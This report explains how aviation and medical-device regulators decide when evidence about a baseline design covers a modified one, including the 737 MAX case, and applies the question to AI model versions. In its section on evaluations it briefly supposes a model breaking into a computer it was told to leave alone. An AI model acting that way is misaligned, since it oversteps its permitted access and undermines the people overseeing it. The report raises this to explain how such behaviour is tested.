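# When Evidence About an Earlier Design Covers a Modified One: Precedents from Aircraft, Medical Devices and Functional Safety, and Their Use for AI Model Versions

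## What has to be true for old evidence to cover a modified design?

Certification is an authority's finding, after examining a product's design, that the design meets a set of safety requirements. It is usually required before anyone may sell or operate the product. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. The maker earns the certificate with evidence from calculations, ground tests and test flights. It then almost always changes the design, for example by stretching the fuselage, fitting a newer engine or replacing a display. The baseline is the accepted design from which the maker starts. A derivative is a modified design that the authority accepts partly on evidence about the baseline. The FAA approves a derivative aircraft with an amended type certificate, which, as defined in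 the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate* (2007), covers both the modification and its effect on the original design.

Approving changes is a large part of the agency's work. From 2013 to 2017 it issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates (Department of Transportation, 2020), which approve changes to existing designs, often by companies other than the original maker.

Three long-established systems allow evidence to be reused in other industries. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a maker shows that a change, and the parts and functions it affects, meet the requirements, while the old findings still cover the rest. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) procedure, a maker can bring a medical device to market in the United States by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold there, called the predicate. Under IEC 61508, an international standard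 for electrical and electronic safety systems, an engineer may argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its documented operating record shows it is dependable enough. AI developers now face a similar problem when they test one model at length, release a successor some months later, and have to decide how much of the testing still counts.

### Why makers reuse evidence

Manufacturers have an obvious reason to reuse evidence, which is to save money. *The Importance of Derivative Airplane Programs* (1977) is advocacy by the manufacturers' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, but it includes concrete figures. Boeing put the development cost of the first 747 at $1 billion, about twice the company's net worth at the 1966 launch. The 747SP, a shortened derivative, took only 10 to 20 percent of that investment. These figures cover all development, not just certification,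 so they overstate the savings from reusing evidence alone.

According to the association, the saving arises because certifying the basic airplane verifies its design margins, which the maker can then trade for more seats or more range. The Boeing 727 grew from 100 passengers to 134 in this way, with 31 percent more range and more powerful engines. A derivative therefore relies on the old tests but may also use up some of the margin they confirmed.

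There is also a safety argument. Ten years of flying gives a design's faults time to come to light, while a new design brings faults that nobody has met yet. Regulators give weight to this. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), lists service experience as one way to show that an older design feature is about as safe as the latest rules would make it.

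Heavy demands on every change can also discourage makers from making their products safer. Until the early 1940s, even an alternative engine required a new type certificate, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997). This was manageable while standards changed little. Once they began to change quickly, a maker could face rules so different from those for its original product that it would make no changes at all, even ones that would have improved safety. In 1957 regulators relaxed the requirement for transport airplanes, partly so that airlines could replace piston engines with safer and more reliable turboprops. But according to the same document, this leniency meant that a product could go through many small amendments and end up substantially different from the original without meeting the newer standards.

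Congress later ordered an independent study of the FAA's practice of approving derivative aircraft. The study concluded that the agency should keep the practice but pay more attention to safety-critical rules (Broderick, *Mitre Urges More Safety Focus In Derivative Evaluations*).

### The four premises

The FAA said in 1997 that an applicant is responsible for the entire altered product, because a change may affect areas that nobody touched, but does not have to repeat the proof for areas where the original proof is still valid. A maker can rely on that exception only if four things are true.

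1. **The baseline evidence was sound.** The old tests and analyses showed what the maker took them to show.
2. **The change is fully described.** The maker knows every respect in which the derivative differs from the baseline.
3. **The effects of the change stay within the area identified.** Whatever lies outside that area behaves as it did before.
4. **The operating conditions have not changed.** The derivative meets the same inputs, environment, users and demands as the baseline.

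Each old result needs its own version of the argument. A test showed that the baseline had some property under certain conditions. The derivative also has that property if its differences from the baseline don't affect the property and people use it under the same conditions. If any of these premises is false, the derivative may still be safe, but the old evidence is no longer a reason to think so.

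A faulty baseline is hard to detect by comparison, because a derivative that matches it passes. The fault can also go unrecognized in the baseline's service record. The FDA found that some manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients at a controlled rate, had reported problems with the cause marked "unknown", and that later analyses traced many of these problems to the design.

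The list of changes to a design is easy to get wrong, for example by missing a supplier's unannounced revision of a part. The FAA tells applicants to include changes for which they plan to reuse previously approved data, as well as earlier relevant changes that never triggered an update of the rules the aircraft must meet.

A maker can check its old test reports, its drawings and its customers' habits, but containment, the premise that a change affects only the parts the maker expects, is a prediction about a product nobody has fully tested. The most direct way to confirm that prediction is to repeat the tests, which the argument was meant to avoid. In an FAA example, adding a tank and a new fuel-conditioning unit to a fuel system affects fuel transfer and quantity indication, so the unaltered old tanks may need fresh proof along with the new one.

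A change in operating conditions can make old evidence inapplicable even when the design stays the same. The FAA's clearest example is an airplane that moves from runways to water. The FAA also lists the aircraft's role and, where relevant, its pilots' training among the assumptions behind a certification.

### An invented example: a pump with a new motor

Suppose a company makes a bedside infusion pump for hospitals, in which rollers turned by an electric motor squeeze a flexible tube and push the drug along it. The supplier stops making the motor, so the company fits a stronger one that is 70 grams heavier and held by the same four screws. Nothing else on the drawings changes. The original pump passed a leak test, a drop test, a dose-accuracy test and a set of alarm tests, and the company wants to reuse as many of those results as it can for the new version.

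The company must measure dose accuracy again, because the motor drives the flow and the old figures don't apply to the modified pump. The FDA's guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends testing at the limits of the pump's operating range, testing the smallest and largest single doses, and showing that the flow stays steady when temperature, pressure or the thickness of the fluid changes.

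The drop test also has to be repeated. When the case hits the floor, the new motor pulls on the same four screws with 70 extra grams, so a result from the lighter motor cannot show that the screws hold.

The original leak test still applies if a simple measurement shows that the peak pressure with the new motor is no higher than the pressure used in that test. The drug stays inside the tubing, the motor never touches it, and the company has changed no joint or valve. But a stronger motor can push harder against a blocked line before it stalls, and a joint that held at the old peak pressure might fail at a higher one.

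The alarm tests are the ones in doubt. The company has changed no alarm component or software, so a review of the parts list would miss them. But suppose the pump detects a blocked line from the current its motor draws, and sounds an alarm when the current passes a limit set for the old motor. If the new motor draws less current for the same force, the alarm will come late or not at all, and the patient will go without the drug while the display shows a normal infusion. The low-battery warning may similarly depend on how fast the old motor drained the battery. The FDA also lists electric motors as a source of magnetic interference and background noise as a reason users miss alarms, so even a louder motor could matter. The company should repeat the blocked-line and battery tests, and check whether the motor could affect any other alarm before keeping that alarm's old result.

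The remaining premises can fail here too. If the new motor contains a small controller that nobody listed, the search for affected functions starts from an incomplete description. If the original drop test used a pump without its drug bag, but nurses carry the pump with a full one, a company that reuses the old procedure will repeat the flaw. And if the company starts selling the pump for home use, an alarm that was loud enough for a staffed ward may not wake a patient's husband in the next room.

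A real American manufacturer would not settle these questions alone. The FDA expects most changes to an infusion pump to need a new 510(k) submission, because these devices have a record of recalls and injuries. It asks for tests on the complete pump system, and if a maker tests only some configurations, it asks for an explanation of why the data also apply to the others.

### "Significant" and "substantial"

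Regulators differ in what they mean by a "significant" or "substantial" change. The FAA calls a change significant if it alters the product's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. The current rules then normally apply to the change and to whatever it affects. A substantial change is so extensive that the maker needs a new type certificate.

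The FDA considers a change to a device significant if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The FAA judges significance at the level of the whole aircraft, engine or propeller, so the FDA can treat a modest swap of parts as significant when the FAA would not treat a comparable swap on an aircraft that way. The two agencies also use "substantial" differently. The FAA uses it to describe a difference, while the FDA uses it mostly in "substantial equivalence", the finding that a new device has the same intended use as its predicate and is as safe and effective.

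The European Union's AI Act has a third usage. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system already on the market that the maker did not foresee in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

### How a language model is made and versioned

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which together determine how likely each possible next token is. Large models have billions of weights or more, and engineers set them by training rather than by hand.

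In pretraining, which comes first, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a scoring procedure rates its attempts. The scores may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes attempts like those that scored well more likely.

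Users interact with a model's weights together with the instructions, tools and safeguards around them. A model version is one released or internally used state of this whole system. The company that runs the model usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of each conversation. It may also give the model tool access, so that the model can search the web, run programs or send messages, and add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

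A developer can make a new version without any training, by rewriting the system prompt or adding a tool, or it can train the existing weights further. Both kinds of version resemble a derivative aircraft. A version from a fresh pretraining run is closer to a new design, even if it keeps the family name and much of the old recipe. Names are a poor guide to how much has changed, as with aircraft. The FAA warns that a new model designation does not necessarily mean a significant change, and that keeping the old designation does not rule one out.

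A developer can't easily describe further training the way the pump company can describe its motor. The developer can list the data it added and calculate exactly how far each weight moved. But often most weights moved a little, and nobody has anything close to a complete account of which weights serve which functions.

Evaluations are tests that developers and outside bodies run on a model version, such as question sets, practical tasks like repairing software, and staged situations in which the model has a chance to misbehave. Some measure capability, which is what the model can do when testers try hard to draw it out, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer, while a propensity evaluation might test whether it breaks into one it was told to leave alone during an ordinary programming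 job. The distinction matters for reusing evidence because a change may affect one and not the other. A new tool can increase what a model is able to do without changing its weights, and fine-tuning could, at least in principle, alter how a model behaves while its capability scores hardly change.

A developer may gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases predate their use in AI, and the FDA recommends that infusion pump makers prepare one consisting of claims, evidence, and the argument that links them. The agency treats each case as specific to one device. A maker may borrow the structure of an earlier case, but should make sure that it applies to the system under development. A developer that reuses an evaluation result from one model version's safety case in the next faces the same problem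 as the pump company with its old leak test, and needs to find whatever corresponds to the peak pressure.

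## How does the FAA decide which rules a changed aircraft must meet?

Every aircraft design has a certification basis, the set of rules it must meet, each as amended at a particular date. Because the rules keep changing, a manufacturer that modifies a twenty-year-old design has to establish which edition applies to each part of the new version and which parts need new proof. The FAA decides both under two federal regulations, 14 CFR 21.19 and 21.101, which together make up the changed-product rule. Its 2016 circular on certification bases, 21.101-1B, gives the working procedure. A manufacturer may use another method, but if it chooses the circular's, it has to follow all of it.

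### The default

By default, the manufacturer must show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules in force on the day of the application for approval. An application lasts five years for a transport airplane (the category that includes airliners) and three years for most other products, so a manufacturer with a slow project cannot keep using the old rules indefinitely. A manufacturer that extends the application for a significant change must meet the rules adopted in the meantime or justify leaving them out.

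An "area" can be a part or a general characteristic such as handling, crashworthiness or how quickly passengers can get out. A change can affect a part that the manufacturer doesn't alter. For example, adding winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag, puts extra load on the wing box, the main structure inside the wing. Even if the wing box is strong enough to carry that load without modification, it is an affected area, because it now carries more than it did when the manufacturer proved its strength.

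The FAA considers an area affected if it needs a new finding of compliance, whichever edition of the rules applies. So a manufacturer that is allowed to use an older rule usually still has to show that the changed airplane meets it. Only an unaffected area keeps both its old rules and its old evidence, and the manufacturer has to give the FAA an acceptable reason for calling it unaffected.

### Significant and substantial changes

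How far the latest rules apply depends on the size of the change. A change is substantial if most of the existing proof of compliance no longer applies to the changed product. In practice, this depends on whether the manufacturer can still argue from similarity to the old design. If the models and methods it used to show that the old design complied are not valid for the new one, it needs a new type certificate. The FAA's examples of substantial changes to transport airplanes include going from four engines to two, moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, and replacing an all-metal airplane with an all-composite one.

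The FAA automatically treats a smaller change as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration, alters its principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions used to certify it. Turning a passenger airplane into a freighter with a large cargo door meets the first test. Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure meets the second, and increasing design weight or thrust by more than 10 percent meets the third.

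These tests apply to the whole aircraft, so replacing steel brakes with carbon ones is not significant, even though the manufacturer has to certify the brakes again. The circular contains tables of examples that the FAA agreed with the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities. A few of the examples have numerical limits, but many are open to interpretation. For instance, a wider engine housing is significant if it affects the performance and handling of the whole airplane, while a "small increase" in width is not. The FAA gives no figure for "small".

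| Size of change | Rules for the affected area | Rules for the rest | New proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | The baseline's rules, if adequate | The baseline's rules | Affected area only |
| Significant | The latest rules, unless the FAA accepts an exception | The baseline's rules | Affected area only |
| Substantial | The latest rules | The latest rules | Whole product, though old data may count if still valid |

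### The exceptions

Section 21.101(b) lets a manufacturer meet an earlier version of a rule in three situations: the change is not significant, the change does not affect the area in question, or meeting the latest rule would be impractical or would add nothing material to safety. The earlier version can't predate the baseline's certification basis, and the manufacturer must still meet any rules that the FAA has made retroactive.

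**If the change is not significant**, the manufacturer may generally stay with the baseline's rules, but the FAA can still find them inadequate. For example, if a manufacturer puts an electronic air data display into an airplane whose rules predate requirements for protection against lightning and strong radio fields, the FAA applies those newer requirements to the display.

**The area is not affected.** Affected and unaffected areas can be parts of the same seat. If a significant change includes a new seat fitting, the seat's structure has to meet the latest strength rules, while the fabric keeps its old flammability rule and test result.

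**The latest rule would not materially improve safety.** A manufacturer can argue this from the product's service record. The circular's example concerns the fuel valve on an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity and air. A later rule required an indicator to show the crew whether the valve was open, closed or moving, but the manufacturer of a derivative aircraft wanted to keep its existing valve, which had no indicator. It cited the fleet's long record with the valve, and electronics that stop the unit from starting and warn the crew if the valve is out of position. The number of valve operations in that record was an estimate that assumed one start and one shutdown per flight. The FAA asks for a record that is large enough and relevant to the hazard, so it matters whether that assumption is right.

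A manufacturer can argue that meeting the latest rule would be impractical. It concedes that the rule would improve safety but argues that the gain is too small to justify the cost. The FAA doesn't consider how rich the company is, or accept the cost of redoing paperwork as a reason.

The circular gives a passenger airplane converted to carry freight as an example of when meeting a newer rule is impractical. If a hole opens in a pressurized fuselage, air rushes out and can collapse the floor, so the rules require the interior structure to survive a hole of a certain size. The original airplane could withstand a hole of 1.1 square feet, but the newer rule required 5.74 square feet. With reinforcements, the converted airplane could withstand 3.65 square feet at the front and 2.65 at the back, and going further would have required major modifications to the floor beams. The FAA let the manufacturer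 use the original rule. The circular describes the design as "nearly in full compliance" with the newer rule, which is generous because the structure could withstand only 64 percent of the required hole size at the front and 46 percent at the back.

### A middle level between old and new rules

The freighter legally had to meet only the old edition of the rule, but its reinforcements brought it partway to the new one. The FAA had accepted the old edition because of those reinforcements, so they had to stay. The FAA records such features on the type certificate data sheet, the public summary of what it has approved, so that later modifications preserve them.

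Manufacturers and regulators call these features additional design requirements and conditions. Another example is a winglet installation that adds fasteners to a wing fuel tank. Fasteners with sealed caps give more protection against lightning than the old rule requires, but do not meet the latest rule. If the manufacturer can show that full compliance with the latest rule would add little safety, it may use the old rule as long as the caps remain part of the design.

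The middle level provides some of a new rule's benefit when the alternative might be none. It also leaves the FAA to negotiate, project by project, what counts as close enough. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), a group of manufacturers, modifiers and trade associations that the FAA convened to review the rule, wants the agency to recognise these conditions formally. The committee has since acknowledged the regulators' worry that the conditions could lead to inconsistent exceptions.

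### A longer fuselage, step by step

The circular divides the procedure into eight steps. Stretching an airliner's fuselage is a good example to follow through them, because this change is in the FAA's tables and comes up several times in the circular.

**Step 1: identify the baseline and the change.** The baseline has to be one specific configuration, not a model name. A plain description of the change, such as "fuselage plug" (an added section of fuselage), is enough at this step. The manufacturer also has to count earlier related changes made since the rules for that area were last updated. If it wants to add 5 percent to the aircraft's weight after earlier increases of 4 percent and 3 percent under the old rules, the FAA treats the increase as about 12 percent, which is over the 10 percent limit.

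**The second step is to check that the change is not substantial.** A stretched airplane is usually similar enough to its baseline for the old methods of proof to work, so it doesn't need a new type certificate.

**Step 3: decide whether to use the latest rules anyway.** If the manufacturer accepts the latest rules for the change and the affected area, nobody has to decide whether the change is significant. The drawback is that these rules then become the starting point for later related changes in the same area. If the manufacturer declines, the process continues to the next step.

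**Step 4: group related changes.** Carrying more passengers requires a longer fuselage, which adds weight and may require more thrust, so these changes belong together. A flight deck upgrade made at the same time has its own purpose, so the FAA judges it separately. The cabin interior belongs with the longer fuselage even if the manufacturer keeps the same seats and panels, because a longer cabin changes the forces in a crash landing and the time passengers need to escape.

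Step 5 is to decide whether each group of changes is significant. The manufacturer proposes an answer and the FAA decides. The FAA's tables list a fuselage stretch as significant because it changes the general configuration and invalidates the certification assumptions, although the principles of construction stay the same.

**In step 6, the manufacturer lists the affected areas and the rules for each.** These can include parts it had no plan to change. In one of the circular's examples, a stretch makes the fuselage 20 feet longer and the airplane heavier, so the manufacturer replaces the two-wheel landing gear with a four-wheel design. The new wheels throw runway debris at the wing in a different pattern, which affects the covers on the wing's fuel tanks.

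**Step 7 is to look for exceptions.** The manufacturer argued that redesigning the covers to meet a newer rule on impact and fire resistance would be impractical. The FAA found that large jets had had two relevant accidents in 200 million departures, one of them with many deaths. The manufacturer expected to build more than 2,000 of the airplanes, each flying five times a day, for a total of roughly 3.7 million departures a year. At the historical rate, that would mean one such accident every 27 years. Since better covers would cost little, the FAA required them. Operators would have needed them anyway under a separate rule.

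For the freighter conversion, the record was four accidents in 200 million departures, and the manufacturer expected the same number of airplanes to fly twice a day. The same arithmetic gives one accident about every 34 years. The expected accident rates were similar, so the two decisions differed mainly because of the cost of stronger floor beams, along with the reinforcements already in place.

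**Step 8: check that the rules are adequate.** The FAA asks whether the rules give an appropriate level of safety for the change, and whether the change creates any unsafe feature. It can add later rules or write special conditions for novel features. The stretched airplane's final certification basis may combine the original rules, rules from intermediate dates and the latest ones.

### How the default was reversed

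Before 2000, a manufacturer that redesigned a component or system had to meet later rules only if the FAA found that the ones on the type certificate were inadequate for the new design. In 1997, after decades of small amendments had let products drift away from their original designs, the FAA proposed to start from the latest rules instead. It adopted that approach in June 2000, which meant the manufacturer had to justify keeping an old rule.

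The 1997 proposal also dropped the old text about inadequate rules, on the ground that the new default would bring in later rules anyway. That reasoning works for significant changes, but other changes are exempt from the default, and this gap matters in the current dispute. A 2012 revision required applicants to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects, rather than for the whole changed product.

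### Can a newer safety rule make a change significant?

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of how the FAA certifies changed aircraft. The FAA and other leading aviation authorities set up the International Authorities Working Group, which recommended reforms. The FAA then convened the industry committee to consider them. The working group and the committee disagree about whether a newer safety rule should affect the decision on whether a change is significant.

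The working group thinks it should, because the old certification assumptions may no longer be valid if regulators have adopted a stricter rule since the baseline was certified and the change affects the area that rule covers. One of its examples is a new wing on an airplane that predates the current rule on fuel tank covers. Another is a new flight deck that presents information to pilots in a new way, on an airplane that predates the current rule on crew alerts.

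The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee rejects this in its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The FAA's own documents support both sides. When it adopted the rule in 2000, the agency said it would consider the latest amendments in deciding whether a change was significant, but its 2016 circular does not allow a change to be classified as significant on the grounds that a later amendment is important. The committee suggests that the FAA may have meant the circular only to protect changes that were clearly not significant.

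Its best argument is that the requirements can be out of proportion to the change. A significant change brings in the latest version of every rule for the affected area, so one new rule about crew alerts could bring in all the others that apply to the flight deck. To avoid that, a manufacturer might leave the old flight deck alone. Regulators had already seen this happen when even an alternative engine required a new type certificate.

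The committee also argues that the authorities' approach would be unpredictable. When the FAA proposes a safety rule, it doesn't assess whether the rule should make later changes significant, and nobody has a way to measure how important an amendment would have to be to do so. Regulators in different countries could reach different answers about the same airplane. And if a rule is important enough, the FAA can already make it retroactive.

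The committee also makes a weaker point, that no newer rule has ever made a change significant that would not have been significant by itself. This is evidence of how regulators have applied the rule, but the working group is asking them to apply it differently. Most committee members are experts from companies that would pay for a stricter reading, although the FAA supplied a co-chair and some members, and foreign authorities sent observers.

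The committee would restore a version of the text dropped in 2000 instead of using the working group's approach. A manufacturer could use earlier rules unless the FAA found them inadequate. The FAA could then apply the new rule on crew alerts without applying every other rule. This addresses the problem of proportion, but not unpredictability so well, because the FAA would still have to judge each case. The FAA would also have to identify the old rules that are no longer good enough, whereas a manufacturer making a significant change has to defend each old rule it wants to keep.

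### The state of the rule in 2026

In July 2026 the committee was still recommending changes to sections 21.19 and 21.101, and the FAA had not adopted them. Two other changes could matter as much as the dispute over newer rules.

The first concerns when a manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Under the 2016 circular, the threshold is reached when "most" of the existing proof no longer applies. The committee would require a new certificate only if nearly all the compliance data had to be re-established, with little or none of it reusable. It would also have the FAA compare the new product with a fixed earlier design, which would make a long series of small changes harder to overlook. The higher threshold would probably lead to fewer new certificates, but the fixed comparison would probably lead to more, so their combined effect is hard to predict. The working group has objected to the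 emphasis on reuse because, in its view, it doesn't matter whether an old finding turns out to be reusable if the FAA has to evaluate it again.

The other change would let the public comment on exceptions, which the FAA currently grants without asking for comment. In 2024 Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it accepts that a requirement is impractical. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants the FAA to commit to this in the introduction to a new rule and to post the proposals on its website. The FAA could skip the comment period if it had already consulted the public on a similar case, or if it thought the proposed level of safety was high enough that comments would add nothing.

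The committee would not extend public notice to exceptions based on the claim that a newer rule adds nothing material to safety. Manufacturers would then have a reason to choose this exception over the other whenever the facts could support either. The working group has proposed merging the two exceptions, which would remove the choice, but the committee says the FAA would then need to reconsider which cases require public comment.

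## How did certification as a changed product bear on the 737 MAX crashes?

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. On 8 March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative, with an amended type certificate. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames both Boeing and the FAA. It also notes that both had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, an unsafe airplane was certified in compliance with the regulations, and the rules for changed products may have been part of the reason.

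### Why Boeing chose a derivative

Boeing had been considering a new airplane to replace the 737. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later the head of Boeing's commercial airplane business told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, because the business case was hard to make. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing announced the re-engined 737 in August 2011. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated that a new airplane would cost around $10 billion and the re-engined one about $3 billion.

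Boeing first sent the FAA its proposal in January 2012 and formally applied on 30 June 2012, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA assembled after the crashes. On the day it applied, Boeing also gave the FAA a paper listing 201 changes from the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, with 94 to the airplane's systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to propulsion and 15 to the payload. The paper briefly mentioned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that later played a critical role in both crashes, as one of several software changes to the flight controls.

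Three weeks later the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change, which made the latest rules the default, so the FAA judged the MAX only partly by the standards of 1967. The certification basis combined rules dating from 1967 to 2012 with some later ones that Boeing chose to meet, along with special conditions and exemptions. In December 2019 the FAA's website still attributed the amended certificate to "minor changes" from the previous model, which is hard to reconcile with its 2012 finding of a significant change.

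### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones, and the 737 sits low to the ground. To keep the engines clear of the runway, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. These changes altered the airplane's aerodynamics, making its nose more likely to pitch up in certain conditions. An airplane whose nose rises too far can stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift to hold it up.

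Boeing dealt with this in software. MCAS, a function of the flight control computer, pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relies on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the sensor reports too high an angle, the computer moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilots.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down in an airplane that was flying normally. When the pilots brought the nose back up, the false reading could set MCAS off again.

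A Boeing engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in December 2015, and in June 2016 other employees raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could keep control if MCAS activated repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had either dismissed these concerns or not dealt with them adequately. After the crashes, Boeing said that MCAS would use both sensors and would no longer activate repeatedly, changes that did not require a different airplane.

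According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing originally designed MCAS to help in high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn. Boeing later modified the software to reduce the nose-up tendency at low speeds as well. The review's chairman said MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. He took it as given that people had failed to address the possible consequences, and asked whether poor communication had contributed.

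Extending MCAS to low speeds raised the same problem that the changed-product rule exists to manage. The second version acted more strongly than the first and in different conditions, so engineers needed to recheck their conclusions about the first. But the rule compares a new airplane with its certified baseline, not successive versions of a new system within the same development programme. A manufacturer can therefore list a change correctly at the start and still end up with an out-of-date description.

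Boeing's plans for pilot training made this harder to notice. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a main principle of the MAX programme was that pilots of the older 737 should not need simulator training to fly the new one. Boeing removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual and rejected an MCAS indicator light. In one simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. A derivative aircraft usually relies on its pilots' existing training as well as on old test reports, and here that gave Boeing a reason to treat a new function as minor.

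### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the new sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the spare flight deck seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the unexpected stabilizer movement or the crew's use of the switches.

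The next morning another crew flew the same airplane out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they fought to control it. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The replacement sensor had previously flown on an older 737, and a repair shop in Florida had rebuilt it in 2017. The older model had no MCAS, so a false reading there could not have set off the same chain of events. A part with a long record in the baseline can become more dangerous in the derivative because the derivative uses its signal for something new.

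On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling operators to add a procedure for a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the airplane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Because the FAA had already published the procedure, the crash is strong evidence that instructions to pilots were not adequate protection against this fault.

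Some commentators have blamed the pilots instead, but experience on older 737s, usually a good reason to trust a crew, gave them no practice with MCAS. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and his first officer for more than 4,200. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but only 103 of them on the MAX, and he had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. His first officer had 207 hours on the 737.

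The earlier flight from Denpasar is the best evidence for the other side, since it shows that a crew could recover if someone recognised the problem. But that crew had a third pilot with no other duties.

### The exception from the crew-alerting rule

A false angle-of-attack reading could set off several alerts as well as MCAS. On the flight from Denpasar, the crew had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The Lion Air crew that crashed faced a similarly confusing set of alerts.

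Since 1982, new airliner designs have commonly included an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system or an Airbus equivalent. These systems display faults on a screen and help pilots decide which to deal with first. By the time Boeing applied to certify the MAX, the FAA's rule on alerts required cues through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and a design that prevents inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. The 737's existing alerts did not meet this rule.

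In a June 2012 presentation obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. Boeing planned to ask for an exception on the grounds that compliance was impractical. The presentation called for help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and for support from Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf. It also said the outcome depended on convincing the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming".

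The FAA acknowledged in February 2014 that it might disagree with Boeing's reasons for some of the exceptions. It recorded that one of Boeing's main reasons for keeping older rules was to maintain a common flight deck across the 737 fleet. The FAA eventually accepted the cost argument, and the 737 remained Boeing's only commercial airplane line without a modern alerting system.

Boeing could estimate the cost of a compliant alerting system fairly well. The safety benefit was much harder to estimate because it depended on how often a crew would face several alerts at once and how well they would cope. Boeing also began preparing its argument when MCAS was still one entry in a list of software changes, so nobody could have counted the benefit of helping pilots through an MCAS failure.

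The presentation also warned that a new alerting system would have "cascading effects on flight deck design and other systems". Boeing therefore recognised that changing the alerts could affect other parts of the airplane, and treated this as a reason not to change them.

It is unclear how much a modern system would have helped. Some experts believe it could have reduced the pilots' confusion, which contributed to both accidents. It would not have corrected the sensor or stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but a clearer display might have given the pilots more time to find the right switches.

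### What the international review found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had 28 members and an independent chairman, Christopher Hart, who had led the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency. The members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX.

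The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process, which was effective for discrete changes but "did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration, and human factors issues". An applicant had to examine the changed parts of the design and the areas they affected, but only in a limited way, and nobody had to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. The team found the assessment of how proposed changes fit with existing systems inadequate, and wanted a fuller one both when the FAA chooses the rules for a changed aircraft and when it checks compliance.

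The MAX illustrates the difference between a discrete change and a cumulative one. An engineer can assess a new engine, a longer nose gear or new control software separately and find each acceptable, but the danger came from how the changes were connected. The engines altered the airplane's handling, the software corrected for this, the software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots had to respond when that sensor failed. A certification engineer would have had to trace the sensor's signal through the airplane, rather than examine the sensor alone, to learn that its failure could be fatal.

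The rule required new proof for affected areas, which in principle should have led engineers to follow that signal. The review mainly criticised the method for finding those areas. Regulators and manufacturers have since proposed better methods.

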